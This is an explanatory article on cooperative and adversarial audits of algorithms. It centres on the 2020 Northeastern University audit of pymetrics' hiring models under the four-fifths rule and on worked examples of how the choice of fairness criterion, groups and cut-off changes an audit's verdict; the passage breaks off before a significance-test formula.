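# Cooperative and adversarial audits of algorithms: who sets the scope, and what a fairness finding then means

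## What makes an algorithmic audit cooperative or adversarial?

In an algorithmic audit, someone examines an automated system against stated expectations and reports a finding. The system might rank job applicants, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, match faces or pick the next video to play. The auditee is the company or public body whose system is being examined. Auditors may be the company's own staff, consultants, academics, journalists, charities or government agencies. Some audits check accuracy, security or legal compliance, and many of the best-known ones have looked for bias against people of a particular race or sex.

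Two honest auditors can examine the same system and report different things because different people chose their questions. Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applicants. One auditor checks whether the tool recommends men and women at similar rates, and correctly finds that it does. Another checks whether the people it recommends do the job any better than the people it rejects, and correctly finds that they don't. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case involving the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Clearview claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups, based on a testing method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. Meanwhile, legal actions in California, Illinois and the European Union concerned how the company had obtained its face data, which an accuracy test does not assess.

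Cooperative and adversarial audits differ mainly in who chooses the questions. In a cooperative audit, outsiders examine a system with the auditee's consent, and the two sides agree on access and scope beforehand. The scope defines which questions, fairness criterion, groups, system, data and period the audit covers. In an adversarial audit, outsiders examine the system without the auditee's consent or help. "Adversarial" describes this arrangement and does not imply hostility.

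In 2021, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues introduced the term "cooperative audit" in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* to describe an examination of pymetrics, a hiring-software vendor, because neither "internal audit" nor "external audit" fit. Employees carried out internal audits, while external audits were done by people with no association with the company and no privileged access. The auditors of pymetrics were university researchers who had read the company's source code.

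Cooperative audits resemble financial audits, in which a company opens its books and an accountant gives an opinion on whether they meet a known standard. Adversarial audits owe more to a social science method called the "audit study". *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces this method to the US housing department in the 1970s, where government economists developed it to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers matched fictitious résumés, some under the name Emily and some under the name Lakisha, and count the replies. The experiment fails if the employers know they are being tested.

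Work in each tradition fits poorly with the other's idea of an audit. Raji and colleagues note that oversight by non-profits, journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing, however much it has exposed. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) follow that convention in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, reserving the word "audit" for examinations with formal access. Wilson and colleagues, who worked cooperatively, concede that a cooperative audit breaks a rule of the classic audit study because the auditee knows it is happening. They tried to compensate by keeping their tests secret from pymetrics.

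### Outside, independent, uninvited

Audits are often classified by who conducts them, though authors use the labels differently. All agree that in a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. Amazon, for example, abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Companies seldom publish the results of such audits.

Definitions of second-party and third-party audits differ. In the conventional version, given by Raji and colleagues, a second-party auditor acts for a customer or other contractual counterparty, usually to check that a supplier has kept to its terms, while a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, counts contractors as second parties and only people with no contractual tie to the target as third parties.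 So when Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018 to assess its entry into Myanmar, it commissioned a third-party audit by the conventional definition and a second-party audit by the survey's. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* differs again, using "internal" for audits that outsiders conduct together with the developer.

The labels matter commercially because "third-party" sounds like a guarantee. When pymetrics marketed its audit as "third-party", researchers objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors.

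Much of the confusion comes from treating three separate ideas as one. Auditors are external if the company doesn't employ them, independent if they have nothing to lose by reporting bad news, and acting without consent if the company hasn't given them permission. Any of these can be true without the others.

A consultancy that needs its client's approval to publish is external but not very independent. A financial auditor can count as independent even though the client pays for the audit, if the safeguards are strong enough. Lam and colleagues consider auditors independent if they either have no contract with the auditee or work under rigorous protections against conflicts of interest. Such protections could include bans on selling the client other services and legal liability for false assurance. A government inspector is external and independent, but the company has to grant access, so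 it isn't really consenting to the audit.

An audit is adversarial when the audited company hasn't given permission for it. The auditor may still have a stake in the result, and the findings may still be wrong. Sandvig and colleagues observe that a misbehaving company's competitors have often been the most likely to investigate it. Competitors are uninvited outsiders, but they have an obvious interest in what the audit finds.

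### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to audit an algorithm, which differ in where the auditor stands.

In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. An example is SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines ran and that travel agents used to book flights on many carriers. Staff at American noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and arranged the ranking to favour American's own flights. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded with a rule entitling anyone who asked to see the ranking criteria and their weights. Even with such disclosure, reading the code may not reveal discrimination, because no program contains a line telling it to reject applicants who aren't white, and a complicated program may behave badly only in combination with particular data. The discussion site Reddit publishes most of its ranking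 code, yet expert programmers have disagreed in public about what one part of it does. They made progress by running it on data and examining the output.

A noninvasive user audit gathers information from ordinary users. Sandvig and colleagues sketch a version in which people agree to share all their search queries and results. This kind of audit doesn't disturb the platform, but it can't easily establish cause, and it needs a sample that varies in the right ways. If it relies on what people say they did, its data will include their memory errors.

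In a scraping audit, a researcher sends a platform repeated automated requests and records the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* did this to Netflix by going through its web addresses and counted 76,897 micro-genres, including "Visually-striking Foreign Nostalgic Dramas".

A sock puppet audit, in which computer programs pose as users, is closest to the old résumé experiments. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) audited housing sites using artificial browsing profiles that each signalled a demographic group or a combination of groups.

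Finally, a crowdsourced audit uses real people, paid or volunteer, instead of programs. The closest thing to an example in 2014 was BiddingForTravel, a website where customers of the travel site Priceline reported their hotel bids and whether they had succeeded. The pooled reports led users to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed was false.

A code audit requires someone to disclose the code, by choice or under a legal order. Surveys, scraping, sock puppets and crowdsourcing can go ahead without permission, although some carry legal risk. However, the design alone does not determine whether an audit is adversarial. Sandvig and colleagues call algorithm audits inherently oppositional, but allow that a company with nothing to hide might agree to a sock puppet audit to win trust. As far as they could tell, Netflix did not object to *The Atlantic*'s counting.

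### Eight decisions

Whatever the design, someone has to make eight decisions before an audit can produce a finding.

1. Question: what the audit is to find out. The Clearview case turned on this.
2. Criterion: the standard against which the auditor judges the system. The news organisation ProPublica compared false alarms in a tool for predicting reoffending, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Other standards exist, and some of them are mathematically incompatible.
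3. Groups: whose results the auditor compares. The US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition regularly for years without measuring demographic differences. It thereby missed, as Raji and colleagues report, that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.
4. System and data: which product and version, and whose records from what period. Eticas wanted the official database on intimate partner violence in Spain for its audit of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of such violence. It couldn't get the database, and turned to a public record of homicide victims.
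5. Tests: what the auditor actually does to the system. Wilson and colleagues hold that the auditee should neither dictate the tests nor, as far as possible, know them in advance.
6. Access: how much the auditor can see. At one end is black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs; at the other, the code, the training data and the staff who built the system.
7. Payment: who bears the cost, and when the money changes hands.
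8. Publication: who may read the findings, and who can delay or edit them. HireVue, another vendor of hiring software, put its auditor's final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

These decisions constrain one another. If a company supplies records with no field for race, it has largely decided which groups the auditor can compare, as well as which data the auditor can use. An auditor with only black-box access may be free to ask how a model was trained but have no way to find out.

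| Decision | Internal audit | Cooperative audit | Legally required audit | Adversarial audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Company | Company and auditor, by contract | Legislature or regulator | Auditor |
| Criterion | Company | Agreed beforehand, often the company's own stated standard | Legislature or regulator | Auditor |
| Groups | Company | Agreed beforehand | Legislature or regulator | Auditor |
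| System and data | Company | Agreed beforehand; company supplies the data | Law names the kind of system; company usually supplies the data | Auditor, from what outsiders can reach |
| Tests | Company | Auditor, within the agreed questions | Law may set a minimum; auditor or company runs them | Auditor |
| Access | Company | Company, on agreed terms | Company, under a legal duty | No one grants it; auditor relies on users, public pages and records |
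| Payment | Company | By agreement; often the company pays | Usually the company pays | Auditor or a funder |
| Publication | Company, which seldom publishes | Contract | Law, where it covers the point | Auditor |

The table describes the usual pattern, but the evidence is stronger for some columns than for others. There is little detailed public evidence on cooperative audits. Wilson and colleagues believed that theirs might be the first documented fairness audit between a willing private company and an outside team. Legally required audits vary with how the rules are written. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and specifies a good deal about them, whereas Lam and colleagues find that most proposed rules give little guidance on how an auditor should work. The auditor in a compliance audit does not always run tests. In the version that Lam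 and colleagues favour, the company runs the assessments and the auditor checks the evidence.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

In American hiring, the criterion has most often come from employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral process produces substantially different outcomes for different groups, regardless of intent. Software developers often reduce the ban on disparate treatment to a rule against giving the model race or sex as an input. That doesn't prevent disparate impact, because a model can pick up the same information from a correlated input, such as a postcode.

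Measuring impact takes two steps. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the system recommends. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the system recommends 50 of the men and 35 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, so the women's impact ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, or "adverse impact". If the system had recommended 40 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8. With more than two groups, an auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and pymetrics calls the lowest of these ratios the minimum bias ratio.

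The ratio is appealing partly because it is easy to calculate, but it leaves a lot out. If the system had recommended 90 men and 75 women, the ratio would be 0.83 and the tool would clear the threshold, even though it rejected women two and a half times as often as men. The ratio also ignores how many people applied, which tests of statistical significance take into account, and it doesn't measure whether the people recommended can do the job.

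Under the legal test, as the law firm Hinckley Allen describes it, a plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate effect. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact. A low impact ratio is relevant to the first step but does not by itself settle that step or the case. A ratio above 0.8 also does not show that the employer has obeyed the law.

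The rule's official standing is now in doubt. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the guidelines, reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to the department's summary, an employer only has to show that a hiring practice is reasonable or useful, or serves a valid business purpose. Former leaders of the agencies disagreed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell, saying that Supreme Court decisions over many years had found both parts of Title VII enforceable as written.

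Agencies have begun to act on the opinion anyway. The law firm NT Lakis reported that the federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its rules, effective July 31. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC projected a final rescission of the interpretive guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Rescission would not repeal disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into the statute and which private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce. Auditors could still compute impact ratios, but they would find it harder to present 0.8 as the threshold federal regulators had chosen.

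### The case for each kind

Cooperation gives auditors access to things outsiders almost never see, such as the system's code. An auditor with the code can check whether a hiring model takes sex as an input, while an outsider must infer this from the model's outputs. Cooperative auditors can also examine a system before it is used on real applicants. Eticas, which conducts both kinds of audit, says that adversarial auditors have to wait until a system is in use and its effects are visible, and that they don't aim for a conclusive assessment of the whole system. A company that has let auditors in is also well placed to fix the problems they find.

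An adversarial auditor gives up most of that to avoid negotiating which questions to ask. Raji and colleagues argue that audits under a company's control drift towards the concerns of its regulators and customers, and towards whatever is easy to measure. A maker of policing software listens to the police who buy it, but the people living where officers use it may want something different. When Eticas looked at facial recognition in the insurance industry, it found existing evidence of bias against women and people of colour, but no tests on people with visible disabilities. A company negotiating the scope of its own audit would have little reason to propose such tests.

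## What did the 2020 audit of pymetrics agree to test, and what did it find?

pymetrics, a New York company founded in 2013, sold employers a system that screened job applicants through online games. In March 2020 it signed a contract with Northeastern University in Boston, and that summer four researchers there, led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson, audited the software. A paper on this "cooperative audit" by Wilson and colleagues followed in 2021.

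*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a survey of 18 vendors' public claims by Manish Raghavan and colleagues, found that several vendors mentioned only "adverse impact", while pymetrics cited the four-fifths rule. pymetrics said it tested every model against that rule before release, retrained any that failed, and abandoned the attempt if retraining didn't work. The auditors wanted to know whether the software did this.

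### How pymetrics built a model

An employer hired pymetrics to build a model for a particular role. A pymetrics job analyst asked what the role involved and how the employer measured performance. Then some of the best performers already in the role, typically 50 to 100, played pymetrics' games. The company had adapted its twelve core games from psychological studies, and players could not win or lose them. The software recorded how people played and turned the record into 64 numerical features. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues later analysed the company's records of real applicants in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which lists risk-taking, processing speed, trust and altruism among the traits pymetrics hoped to capture.

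A data scientist at pymetrics then put together three sets of players:

- The "in group" consisted of the employer's high performers.
- The "out group" was a sample of past players from pymetrics' database, meant to resemble the people likely to apply.
- The "bias group" typically held more than 10,000 past players who had given their sex and race in an optional survey, with equal numbers from each demographic group.

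The model learned only from the in group and the out group. It was a support vector machine, a standard method for finding the boundary that best separates two classes of examples. Applicants who played like the employer's high performers got high scores. This could introduce bias, because if those high performers were nearly all white men, the model might learn to favour whatever was distinctive about how white men played.

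pymetrics used the bias group to catch this. It ran each candidate model on those players and compared selection rates, separately for sex and for race. The result depended on where it drew the line. Employers could choose their own cut-offs, but usually an applicant below the 50th percentile of scores was "Not Recommended", one between the 50th and 70th was "Recommended", and anyone higher was "Highly Recommended".

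pymetrics' policy was to release a model only if the lowest impact ratio was at least 0.8 at both the 50th and 70th percentile cut-offs. Suppose 56% of white players and 46% of Black players score above the 50th percentile. The impact ratio is 0.46 ÷ 0.56 = 0.82, which meets the threshold. If 35% of the white players and 27% of the Black players score above the 70th percentile, the ratio there is 0.27 ÷ 0.35 = 0.77, and the model fails.

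To find such a model, the software searched for a combination of features that predicted well with little bias. If it found none, the job analyst could reconsider with the employer which employees the model should learn from.

pymetrics said it also back-tested its models every year after release, against the people who had actually applied, and replaced any that failed. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the white paper Wilson, Mislove and colleagues delivered to the company, quotes an internal guide to fairness testing. Under that guide, staff were to test each combination of position and location separately, and to check statistical significance as well as the impact ratio.

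### What the two sides agreed

The contract, Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, came with a work plan that defined fairness in advance. Under that definition, any model ready for release had to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 between gender or racial groups, and pymetrics must not release a model that it couldn't bring up to that level. Within these terms the auditors pursued five questions:

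1. Correctness: does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the company's documents describe, for all seven groups (men, women, and Asian, Black, Hispanic, white and multiracial people)?
2. Direct discrimination: do the models take race or sex as an input?
3. Circumvention: can someone get a biased model past the checks by corrupting the training data?
4. Human safeguards: would anything stop a careless or malicious employee from releasing a biased model?
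5. Assumptions: could the way pymetrics prepares its data make the fairness test misleading?

To answer them, the auditors received the source code, internal manuals and eight "notebooks", the working documents in which pymetrics' data scientists combined code with its results. One notebook was a blank template, and the other seven recorded completed client projects. pymetrics had picked five of these at random from the previous six months, and included a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness tests. Only the seventh came with the data used to build and test its model. The auditors gave it most of their attention, and their statistical results come from it.

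### What the auditors found

Pymetrics passed the audit's correctness check. The auditors read the code that calculated the minimum bias ratio and found nothing wrong with it. The code covered all seven groups, and the notebook displayed the results to the data scientist several times. The code was consistent across all the notebooks except the heavily customised one.

The models did not take race or sex as inputs either, and the training data contained no demographic information or obvious stand-ins for it, such as postcodes. Wilson and colleagues write in the white paper's summary that pymetrics used demographic data only in tests after training, but their fuller description includes earlier uses. Before training, the data scientist saw how each feature correlated with demographics and could remove those that were obviously biased. The search also used the minimum bias ratio to decide which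 features to explore. Demographic data therefore influenced which model pymetrics chose.

To test circumvention, the auditors acted as a dishonest employer that could supply any in group it liked. Such an employer might send only white men, or have one employee play the games 50 times and pass the results off as those of 50 people. The auditors made up skewed in groups of this kind and fed them to the software. Sometimes the software found no model that met the four-fifths rule and stopped. In other cases it found a compliant model despite the skewed data. The auditors never obtained a biased model that the code failed to flag.

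The defence worked because the employer supplied the in group and pymetrics supplied the bias group. A dishonest employer could distort what the model learned, but could not influence who was in the group pymetrics used to test it. The auditors thought their imaginary employer was unrealistically powerful, since a real one would have to fake large amounts of gameplay and deceive the job analyst. They did not try attacking the system as an insider.

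Insiders had an easier route, because the software let a data scientist train a model, skip the bias check and upload the model for use, and the production system did not repeat the check. pymetrics relied on people to prevent this. The data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, copying in figures such as each group's pass rate and explaining any significant departure from the standard process. A second data scientist then reviewed the checklist and the notebook before release.

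Wilson and colleagues concluded that this review offered "a reasonable level of assurance" against negligence and malice, because two employees would have to collude to release a biased model deliberately. They were judging how pymetrics had designed the process. The auditors had ruled out insider attacks, so they did not try to get a bad model past a reviewer, and they report no figures on how often reviewers caught mistakes.

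### The tests on missing data

For the question about assumptions, the auditors concentrated on missing data. Some players skipped a game or lost their connection partway through. By default, pymetrics dropped anyone missing more than two games and filled the remaining gaps with the median value for all players. If one group has more gaps than the others and also plays differently, using the overall median makes its members look more typical than they are, which might hide a disparity from a fairness test.

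The data met both conditions. In two games the auditors use as examples, about 80% of players had no missing features, but most of the others were missing all or most of them. Black players tended to have more missing features. The groups also played differently. Depending on the statistical test, 30% to 47% of features had significantly different distributions for men and women, and 18% to 33% of comparisons between racial groups showed significant differences.

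Next, the auditors compared the median with six other ways of filling in missing values. From the 10,786 players in the bias group, they took the 8,120 with complete records and deleted between 10% and 50% of the values at random. They then filled the gaps with each method and compared the results with the true values. The median did worst, and the best method was a decision tree, which estimates a missing value from the player's other features. Random deletion is a somewhat artificial test, since the real gaps tended to come in clusters.

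However, the fairness result hardly changed when the auditors filled the real gaps with the better methods and retested pymetrics' model. The model still satisfied the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, well beyond the usual 50th and 70th. The auditors concluded that the company's crude method had not produced a misleading pass, at least in this project.

The auditors also tried building new models with the better methods, and their two accounts of the results differ. In the paper, they report finding no alternative that beat the original on fairness or predictive performance. In the white paper, Wilson and colleagues report that the decision-tree version had a significantly higher minimum bias ratio at the 80th percentile, and they call it the "fairest" model overall. However, its recall, the share of high performers that a model correctly picks out, fell from 0.75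 to 0.68. Another version, which averaged several decision trees, roughly matched the original on fairness and had slightly better recall, at 0.77. The auditors suggested that this method might be the best choice but warned that the result might not hold for other data.

### What they left out, and why

The published list of exclusions is longer than the list of questions. pymetrics and the auditors agreed on some exclusions beforehand, while others cover things the auditors were not qualified or able to examine.

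| Left out | Basis | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the four-fifths rule and minimum bias ratio were the right standard | Agreed with pymetrics | pymetrics thought them appropriate to its business, and US regulators had proposed them |
| The choice of race and gender categories | Agreed with pymetrics | The EEOC defines them as protected |
| Combinations of categories, such as Black men | Agreed with pymetrics | The EEOC does not treat them as protected |
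| Whether to correct bias before or during training instead of testing afterwards | Agreed with pymetrics | The alternatives need complete demographic data, which employers may not have or share |
| Whether the games measure ability or predict job performance | Auditors' expertise | Beyond their competence as computer scientists |
| New numerical and logical reasoning games | Data | The auditors had no data from these games |
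| Models customised for particular clients | Access | The auditors could not examine each custom process |
| How well the models predict | Auditors' focus | Fairness was the main concern |
| Back-testing of released models | Not stated | None |

The auditors also left out pymetrics' other products, its cybersecurity and its compliance with privacy law.

Wilson and colleagues also give a legal reason for leaving out combinations of race and sex, which pymetrics had expressed interest in exploring. The company sometimes chose a less accurate model that met the four-fifths rule over the most accurate one, and it could defend that choice by citing the regulators' guidelines. If it gave up accuracy to meet a standard that regulators had not set, such as equal treatment of Black women and white men, someone might have grounds to sue.

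That is a reason for pymetrics to be careful about which models it chooses, but a weaker reason not to measure, because the auditors could have calculated ratios for combined groups without asking the company to change anything. Still, publishing a disparity might have left pymetrics with a known problem that it felt unable to fix safely.

Whether the games predict job performance matters at least as much to an employer, who may have to defend them in court as job-related. Raghavan et al.'s *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* had recorded only a small case study as pymetrics' published evidence of validity. The company showed the Northeastern auditors a confidential presentation on its validation studies, and the auditors urged it to publish the results.

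Excluding customised models could also matter a good deal. According to the white paper, a client could have pymetrics add or remove game features, change which demographic groups it compared, or replace the four-fifths rule with a different standard. The audit's findings apply only to the standard process, and the auditors don't say how many clients departed from it.

Back-testing is the hardest exclusion to explain. The work plan that Northeastern University and pymetrics signed included a session in which company staff would explain the review that typically followed a model's first 12 months in use. The paper lists back-testing among the things the auditors did not examine, but gives no reason. They checked whether models passed testing on the bias group before release, but not how those models had treated real applicants afterwards.

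### Money, secrecy and editorial control

pymetrics paid $104,465 for the audit. The auditors had considered working for free to avoid a conflict of interest, but worried about setting a precedent that would shut out auditors without other funding. They also thought it exploitative to expect graduate students to work unpaid. After consulting other academics, they accepted the money as a grant to the university, which set it aside for the audit team. It came in three instalments that did not depend on the results. The last was due within 30 days of the project's end on July 31, 2020, and the final report within 60 days. The auditors say they had received all of it before they delivered their findings.

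Much of the audit's paperwork is public. Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page includes the contract and work plan, the budget, the final report and a non-compete agreement in which Wilson promised not to work for any of pymetrics' competitors.

The contract required the auditors to show pymetrics any proposed publication 30 days in advance. The company could ask them to remove proprietary information, but it could not edit the findings or otherwise limit their circulation. If the findings were negative, it could use the 30 days to start fixing the problems and have the auditors record those efforts in the report. The university kept "full and final editorial control". At the company's request, the auditors redacted one section of the published white paper, a detailed account of how pymetrics trained its models.

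The contract also required the auditors to delete pymetrics' data within 24 hours of the project's end and barred them from using it for any other project, including a continuation of this one. They were free to discuss their results, but after the deletion they no longer had the data to re-examine them.

To keep their tests secret, the auditors asked pymetrics' staff only general questions and didn't explain why they needed technical help or extra data. By their account, the company knew beforehand only that the audit was happening, which part of the product it covered, and that they might use "fake" or synthetic data. But the work plan described experiments with training samples made up entirely of white men, or 90% white men, and the auditors later reported using samples that over-represented white men. pymetrics therefore knew the outline of at least one attack several months ahead, though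 it could have exploited this only by doctoring the code or the notebooks.

### The caveats and the verdict

The auditors took it on good faith that the documents, code and data they received were representative of what pymetrics used. After finishing their analysis, they watched a company data scientist train, test and release a model, and the process matched the one they had studied, which gave this assumption some support. They made no claims about pymetrics' practices before or after summer 2020.

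The auditors were less sure about the bias group, which pymetrics drew from people who had played the games in the past and had chosen to answer the demographic survey. They might differ from the applicants for a given job, so a model could pass on the bias group and still fail on the applicants. The auditors could not test this directly and relied on information from the company.

pymetrics told them that more than 75% of players completed the survey. It also gave them an internal study of about 40,000 people, using data from four clients, which found that willingness to disclose did not vary much between demographic groups. Other company data showed players from 191 countries, about 40% of them from the United States, and models covering 16 of the 23 major occupational groups in a US government classification. The auditors found this somewhat reassuring, but said it did not guarantee that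 the bias group was diverse enough for every job. They expected back-testing to catch the cases where it wasn't. Since they had not audited back-testing, that part of their reassurance rested on the company's own description.

In the paper, Wilson and colleagues say they are "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to the exclusions and limitations they list. They repeat the sentence almost unchanged in the white paper, but there they also explain what they mean. They confirm that the code faithfully carries out the testing process pymetrics describes, and that this process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule" for the EEOC's categories of gender, race and ethnicity. The second claim goes further than the first because it concerns the models as well as the code that checks them, and the evidence for it came from players in pymetrics' database.

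The two documents also have different authors. The four Northeastern researchers alone wrote the white paper, which their contract with pymetrics required. After the audit, they and the company agreed to produce the conference paper together. Four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics, including Frida Polli, the chief executive, and Kelly Trindel, whom the contract names as the company's technical representative. According to a footnote, the pymetrics authors contributed to the manuscript's background, design and discussion, but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

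Outside the two documents, Polli described the audit in broader terms, saying in Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* that pymetrics had hired the Northeastern team to make sure its tests did not produce a disparate impact on race or gender. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier argued that without agreed standards, reports like those from pymetrics and HireVue were not audits. Carrier had a stake in the question because he runs ForHumanity, an organisation that had launched a certification course for AI auditors.

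## How can the agreed terms decide a fairness verdict?

The pymetrics auditors started with a fixed criterion, fixed groups, two standard cut-offs and a pool of past players. Changing any one of these terms can reverse the verdict, even if no one cheats or makes a mistake. Some invented examples show how.

### Criterion

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 60 of the As but only 40 of the Bs could do it well. A perfect predictor recommends exactly those 100 people. Its impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67, so it fails the four-fifths rule. Choosing by coin flip would recommend about 50 people from each group and pass with a ratio of about 1.0, even though about half of the people recommended couldn't do the job well.

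The perfect predictor could meet the rule only through deliberate errors, either recommending 48 Bs, eight of them unqualified, or turning away ten qualified As. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the opinion that rejected the federal guidelines, objects to this kind of pressure. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters outperformed others on a promotion exam. The department could keep the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or discard them and deny people promotion because of their race.

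However, the example makes the predictor look better than it may be by assuming that someone knows who can do the job. Employers often have only performance reviews or salaries to go on. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* warns that a model trained on such measures may rate people as competent when their success came partly from past workplace bias. If the 60 and the 40 came from biased reviews, a "perfect" predictor would reproduce the bias and fail the four-fifths rule.

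The guidelines address this problem by treating a low ratio as the start of an inquiry. In the text published by the EEOC (2024), a procedure with adverse impact generally counts as discriminatory "unless the procedure has been validated", meaning that the employer has evidence linking it to the job. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* describes three kinds of acceptable evidence: scores that correlate with results such as sales, a test that resembles the work, or a test that measures a trait the job requires. The perfect predictor would have excellent evidence of the first kind, while the coin would have no evidence of any kind. Probably nobody would ask for evidence about the coin, though, because the agencies do not usually expect validation when the whole selection process shows no adverse impact.

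That makes the pymetrics audit's omission of job validity serious. Choosing candidates by coin flip could also pass a test based on the impact ratio alone. Vendors' websites had a similar gap in the 2019 survey, with 15 of the 18 vendors mentioning bias or compliance but only five mentioning validation.

### Criteria that conflict

An auditor might try to avoid the choice by requiring a system to meet several criteria at once. This is usually impossible, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved. They considered scores that estimate the probability that a person has some property, such as being able to do a job, and set three conditions:

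- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of 0.7, 70% have the property, and this holds in each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the property get the same average score in both groups.

A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the property is equally common in both groups. It can come close to all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the property is nearly equally common in both groups. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives a version of this result for yes-or-no predictions and their error rates, and credits it to Kleinberg and colleagues and to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova.

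The conflict arises because the two groups of invented applicants contain different numbers of qualified people. Suppose an imperfect tool finds 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it recommends in each group are qualified. In group A, it must recommend 48 of the 60 qualified people and 12 of the 40 unqualified ones. In group B, it must recommend 32 of the 40 qualified people and 8 of the 60 unqualified ones. An unqualified applicant therefore has a 30% chance of being recommended in group A and a 13% chance in group B. Nobody can close that gap while keeping both 80% figures, because those figures and the numbers of qualified and unqualified people in each group determine all the counts.

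The vendor could say that its recommendations were equally reliable for both groups, a critic could reply that the tool recommended unqualified members of group A more than twice as often as unqualified members of the other group, and both would be right. The dispute over COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that ProPublica examined, was much the same.

Equal selection rates are a separate requirement from these three conditions. The perfect predictor meets all three and still fails the four-fifths rule. Kleinberg and colleagues note that equal average scores are sometimes a central goal or a legal requirement, but are neither feasible nor desirable in many uses of risk scores. Their theorem means that someone has to choose a criterion, but it doesn't show which one an auditor should use.

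### Groups

Suppose a tool screens 400 people, 100 from each combination of race and sex, and recommends these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The tool recommends 50% of men and 50% of women, and 50% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, so the ratio of selection rates is 1.0 for sex and for race when each is considered alone. But it recommends only 40% of Black women, compared with 60% of Black men, a ratio of 0.67. The rate for white men is also 40%.

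An auditor could follow the federal guidelines exactly and still miss this, because EEOC rules ask employers to keep records by sex and by race, but not by combinations of the two. Lam and colleagues' audit criteria require every combination. They allow an auditor to accept the exclusion of a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample if the evidence justifies the exclusion and includes the group's size and selection rate.

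### Cut-off

Many tools produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to count as a recommendation. In another invented case, two groups' scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with equal spread and averages only 0.15 standard deviations apart. The curves almost coincide, but the fairness verdict still depends on the cut-off.

| Higher-scoring group passing | Lower-scoring group passing | Impact ratio | Gap in percentage points |
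|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.0% | 0.88 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 25.0% | 0.83 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 7.6% | 0.76 | 2.4 |

The ratio drops below 0.8 once the cut-off admits slightly less than 20% of the higher-scoring group. In the far tails of the two curves, a small difference in averages leads to a large proportional difference in how many people score above the cut-off. The gap in percentage points shrinks at the same time, so an auditor who measured differences instead of ratios would conclude that the tool became fairer as it became stricter.

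Something similar can happen with real scores. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), researchers had a language model rate job candidates from 1 to 5 and computed impact ratios with the pass mark at 3, 4 and 5. At 3 they found near parity by race and by sex. This is expected because only about 5% of candidates scored below 3, and the impact ratio can hardly be low when nearly everyone passes.

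The employer, rather than the vendor, may set the cut-off that matters. An employer who receives a ranked list and calls only the top tenth has applied a 10% cut-off, whatever label the software gives the other candidates. Under the federal guidelines, evidence good enough to support using a test as a pass/fail screen may not be good enough to support ranking people by their scores.

### Sample size

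To take account of how many people stand behind an impact ratio, auditors commonly use a two-proportion z-test, which asks how surprising the observed gap would be if the groups' true selection rates were equal:

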